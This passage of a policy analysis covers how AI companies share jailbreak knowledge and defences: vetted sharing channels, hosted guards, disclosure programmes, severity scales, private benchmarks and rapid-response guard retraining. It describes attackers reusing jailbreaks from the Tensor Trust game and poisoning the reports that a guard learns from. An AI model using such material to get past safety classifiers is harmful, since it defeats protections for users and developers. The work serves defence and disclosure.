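Anthropic has also described what its cybersecurity classifiers for Claude Fable 5 should block. It sorts requests into four groups, from clearly harmful ones, such as writing ransomware, to harmless ones, such as debugging. The classifiers also block many borderline requests as a "safety margin". Anthropic describes this margin only in general terms, so an attacker learns only roughly where the boundary lies.

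The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by large AI developers, covers more companies in less detail in its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025). The report describes the safeguards that the Forum's members use or are researching, and the known limitations of those safeguards.

These publications mainly help companies that can train their own classifiers. FAR.AI's tests showed that even large companies do not always use what others have made public.

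### Sharing among vetted companies

The Forum also runs a private channel. Its director, Meserole (2026), told a hearing that the Forum has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* says the members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses in AI models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities. This information is what economists call a club good, something that a group shares but can withhold from outsiders. Attackers are unlikely to see what the members share, but most deployers are unlikely to see it either.

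About a year later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that exchanging collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols had helped members strengthen their models. It did not report how many jailbreaks they had shared or how many they had fixed as a result. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, want the members to use the channel heavily and to publish how much they use it.

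The Forum's members do not include SpaceXAI, whose Grok 4.5 was the cheapest to break of the models FAR.AI tested. Mistral and NVIDIA, which publish guards, are not members either, nor are the Chinese developers of leading open-weight models. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, so small deployers will probably have to wait. Google is a member, but its Gemini did poorly in FAR.AI's tests, so a company can have access to other companies' findings without acting on them.

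The Open Secure AI Alliance, another industry group, may reach different companies. It plans a Shared AI Findings Exchange, according to *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026).

### Running the guard for others

A developer can also keep a guard on its own computers and let other companies send it messages to check. OpenAI has long offered a moderation service of this kind. A company that builds a product on a hosted Claude model is protected by Anthropic's classifiers without having a copy of them.

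A guard run by a provider suits small deployers better than a published method because they need no special hardware or training data. The provider can also repair the guard for all its customers at once.

Attackers can also become customers, so hosting a guard only slows their attempts to study it. Nobody seems to have measured how much protection hosting adds.

In return, customers have to send their users' messages to another company and accept its judgement about what to block. Anthropic says its safety margin for Fable 5 catches many harmless requests it would prefer to allow, and customers willing to take more risk cannot shrink that margin. Customers can also lose the service without doing anything wrong. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that, days after Fable 5 launched, the US government shut down access to it because of an alleged jailbreak.

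### Giving each deployer a different version

Deployers could alter their copies of a shared guard by retraining them on their own examples, writing their own policies or combining them with other checks. A jailbreak that attackers develop on the public version, or that beats one deployer's copy, may then fail against another copy.

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives an indirect reason to expect this to help. It cites several comparisons of defences, including one that tested nine defences against 19 attacks, and no comparison found a defence that was best in every case. But those defences were designed separately, and altered copies of one guard may have much more in common.

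Results from an online game suggest that small alterations may not be enough. In Tensor Trust, players wrote instructions for a language model that guarded a virtual bank account, and tried to break into one another's accounts. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, analysed the game's records from June 2023 to February 2024. Only 7.9% of attacks on other players succeeded, but five of the most widely reused attacks each beat between 44% and 79% of the players who received them. The players had written their own instructions, but GPT-3.5 Turbo was the defending model in 78% of attacks. Chen and colleagues chose these five because many players reused them, so they were far more effective than typical attacks, but a real attacker would also choose the best attacks available.

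This suggests that a deployer who changes only a guard's written policy may leave the guard's main weaknesses in place. Deeper changes, such as retraining, take more work, and the deployer may have to repeat them whenever the original developer releases a fix.

### Why weaknesses go unreported

A developer can fix only the weaknesses it knows about, and outsiders find many of them. Barton-Cooper, who manages research at the training programme MATS, and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, argue that outsiders often have nowhere safe to report a jailbreak.

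They found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a definite route for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies pay for reports of jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but only from people they have accepted and who sign a non-disclosure agreement. The companies judge the reports by criteria that those people cannot see. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

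The secrecy agreements are a particular problem for shared defences because a jailbreak often works on several companies' models, and someone who has reported it to one company may not be free to warn the others. Companies may also have a legal reason to ignore reports, because a record that they knew about a danger could help someone sue them.

Google says programmes for reporting jailbreaks are the wrong solution because fixing these problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples.

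Under one proposal, companies would accept jailbreak reports all year, publish their grading criteria and regularly share data about jailbreaks. Secrecy agreements would still cover the full prompts and harmful answers, but researchers could warn governments and other affected companies, and could describe their work in general terms after a fix. Later, an independent clearinghouse would grade each report, notify every affected company at once and set a deadline for fixing the problem, after which the researcher could publish. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for software since 1988.

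Their evidence comes mostly from the companies' published rules and their own experience, so it does not show how many jailbreaks go unreported. But an existing Anthropic programme shows that a company can accept much of what they propose. Anyone can report a cybersecurity jailbreak in Fable 5 without signing a secrecy agreement, and may tell other affected companies about it. However, the programme does not pay for reports and does not cover biological or chemical weapons.

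Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, say that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations can take a day or more of filling in forms. They built FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool, to reduce this work. It requires six pieces of information, with up to 30 fields in all, and prepares one report for every developer, security body and database that the flaw affects. When they released it in July 2026, it was still a demonstration, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive its reports.

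### When a report becomes a weapon

A report that contains a working jailbreak can help its readers attack as well as defend. Tensor Trust provides unusually direct evidence of this, because players could read every attack on their accounts. Of the attacks that had beaten them, players used 10.0% against somebody else within a week. They used only 0.03% of comparable attacks that were circulating but had never reached them.

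The owners of breached accounts came back within a week in only 27% of cases. When they did, they changed their defence 78% of the time and used the attack on others 45% of the time. In the 203 cases that allowed a full comparison, the success rate of similar attacks fell by 24.5 percentage points more against the repaired account than against other players.

Unlike the players, companies that receive reports are not rewarded for attacking one another, so these percentages would not carry over to them. But receiving a successful attack did not make players more likely to start attacking, and reuse came mainly from players who were already attacking. If people outside the game behave similarly, the danger of sharing a report depends heavily on who receives it, which is an argument for vetting recipients. Chen and colleagues also suggest testing reports that describe a technique without giving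 the full text.

### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

Companies that share reports need to agree on which ones are urgent. Anthropic's draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, which it developed with industry partners in 2026, has five levels, from 0 to 4, and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on four scores:

- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
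- how many kinds of harmful task it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily attackers can find it

Anthropic's measure of how serious a jailbreak is includes a score for how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that is already public gets the highest score, and one that a trusted person has kept secret can get zero. Publishing a jailbreak before anyone has fixed it can therefore make it more serious by this measure. If attackers can get the same help from other tools, the jailbreak's overall level is 0 because it gains them nothing.

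The scale does not directly count how many companies a jailbreak affects, although assessors can raise the final level if they think the scores understate the danger. This number matters when many deployers use the same guard. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives higher scores to jailbreaks that work on more models and more companies' products.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks, which considers what a jailbreak lets attackers do, how widely it works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). It is too early to know whether a common scale will get jailbreaks fixed sooner.

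### Tests that keep their questions private

A benchmark, or standard test, can also help attackers if it includes working jailbreaks. And if developers can see the questions, they can train their models to pass without making them safer in general. MLCommons, a group that develops AI benchmarks, tried to avoid both problems in October 2026.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models with 264 harmful requests, first as written and then with jailbreaks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Safety fell by about 21 percentage points among the three smallest models, though that is too few models to establish a pattern. Small deployers often choose small models because they cost less to run, so these deployers may most need extra safeguards.

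MLCommons published each model's overall result, the rules for judging answers and the judging system's error rates. It withheld the jailbreaks, the code and the settings that would help someone fool the judging system, but it reserves the full evidence for approved auditors and researchers. By the time of publication, one member organisation had reviewed how MLCommons implemented the attacks.

It also withheld each model's results for individual kinds of harm, partly because its automatic judge still made too many errors. Maple and colleagues treated every decision to publish as irreversible and considered the worst realistic harm rather than the most likely one. The AI security company Gray Swan makes a similar compromise in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes results for each model but keeps the test questions private.

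Deployers can use such results to choose a model without paying for the tests, but they do not have the details needed to fix a particular weakness.

### Learning from the first attack

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Rapid Response* that developers concentrate on repairing defences quickly, since none had proved unbreakable. When a jailbreak gets through, a language model writes many variations of it. The developer then trains the guard on these variations and on harmless messages, so that it learns to recognise the jailbreaks without blocking everything.

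The test used six kinds of jailbreak, three main models and the guard Llama Guard 2. After the guard was trained on one example of each kind, the success rate of similar attacks fell by 99.6% on average. For altered versions that the guard had not been trained on, it fell by 93.6%. About 12% of attacks got through when the guard was trained only on the original examples, compared with 1.3% when it was also trained on up to 1,000 variations of each kind. The guard refused only slightly more harmless messages than before.

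These were older models, and the attacks came from fixed programs, not people trying to get around the repair. The method also doesn't prevent the first successful attack, so Peng and colleagues warn that it may be inadequate when a single harmful answer can cause serious damage. It works better against misuse that takes many exchanges, because the developer has time to notice.

Anthropic has since made the method part of its safeguards, as *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) confirms. The paper also shows that attackers can mislead the guard by contaminating the reports it learns from.

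### What companies could learn together

If one example is enough to start a repair, companies that share what they see could respond much sooner. Suppose attackers use a new jailbreak against ten companies, and each company has a 10% chance of noticing it on any given day. A company on its own takes ten days on average to notice the jailbreak. If all ten share, the chance that at least one notices on the first day is 65%, and the average wait falls to about a day and a half.

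This gives deployers some strength in numbers. A company that has never built a guard can still notice an attack and warn the others.

However, one report may be enough, so each company has a reason to leave the reporting to another, which is the volunteer's dilemma again. Suppose several companies notice the same attack, none knows whether another has reported it, and reporting costs each a tenth of what it gains from a repair. At the game's balance point, the chance that nobody reports is 1% with two companies and 8% with ten. A clearinghouse could reduce this risk by making reports cheaper or paying for them.

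*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that no single deployment faces enough attacks for new ones to be understood quickly. It proposes giving open-source guards a shared feed of known attacks, digitally signed so that users can check who published it. The paper identifies only one such feed for language models. A signature shows where a report came from but doesn't guarantee that it is honest, so a contaminated report could mislead every guard that learned from it.

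Privacy rules can also stop companies from passing on their users' messages. *BinaryShield* (2025) proposes sharing a coded fingerprint of an attack instead of the message. Other services could then search their old records for the same attack and watch for new attempts. The design is for services within one organisation that privacy rules prevent from sharing messages, so sharing between rival companies would go beyond it.

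A general description of a jailbreak is the safest kind of report, but it isn't enough for Peng's method, which needs at least one real example. One solution would be to give the examples to a few vetted developers, who would repair the guard for everyone else to use. Small deployers would get the protection without handling working jailbreaks, but they would depend on those developers for repairs.

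### Who should have access?

Withholding a guard from attackers can backfire if a deployer that needs it can't get it either. Suppose two large companies and one small one run models capable enough to help an attacker. The small company's model costs $100 to break. A good guard raises the cost to $5,000 if attackers have no copy, but only to $1,000 if they can download it.

| Who can use the guard | Cost of breaking a large company's model | Cost of breaking the small company's model | Lowest price for an attacker |
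|---|---|---|---|
| The two large companies | $5,000 | $100 | $100 |
| Anyone, as a download | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| All three, as a hosted service | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

Open release is better than vetted sharing here, even though it makes the guard much easier to break. But if the small company's model were too weak to help an attacker, vetted sharing would be better, because the lowest price that mattered would then be $5,000 instead of $1,000. Hosting is best in both cases, but only if the small company accepts the service and attackers learn little from using it.

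Tighter access also means fewer people can check whether a defence works. Outsiders cannot judge the Forum's sharing from a statement that it has helped, and a company that grades its own jailbreak reports has a reason to understate them. Giving independent auditors access, as MLCommons does, can restore some of that scrutiny without making the details public.

The arrangements also affect the six conditions under which free-riding can help a group:

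| Condition | What brings it closer | What works against it |
|---|---|---|
| The benefit levels off | Pooled reports, since one example can be enough for a repair | Separate versions, since each may need its own repair |
| Contributing has a real cost that others can avoid | A hosted service, which saves customers from building a guard | Publishing only the method, since others must still train their own |
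| There is strength in numbers | Pooled reports, since more companies are watching | Vetted sharing with only a few members |
| There are enough contributors | Vetted sharing among companies that build safeguards | A hosted service that depends on one provider |
| The contest ends in time, or contributors remain | Rapid response, which shortens each contest | Secrecy agreements that delay warnings to other companies |
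| The adversary gains nothing from the good | Vetted sharing and private test questions | Sending working jailbreaks to a wide audience |
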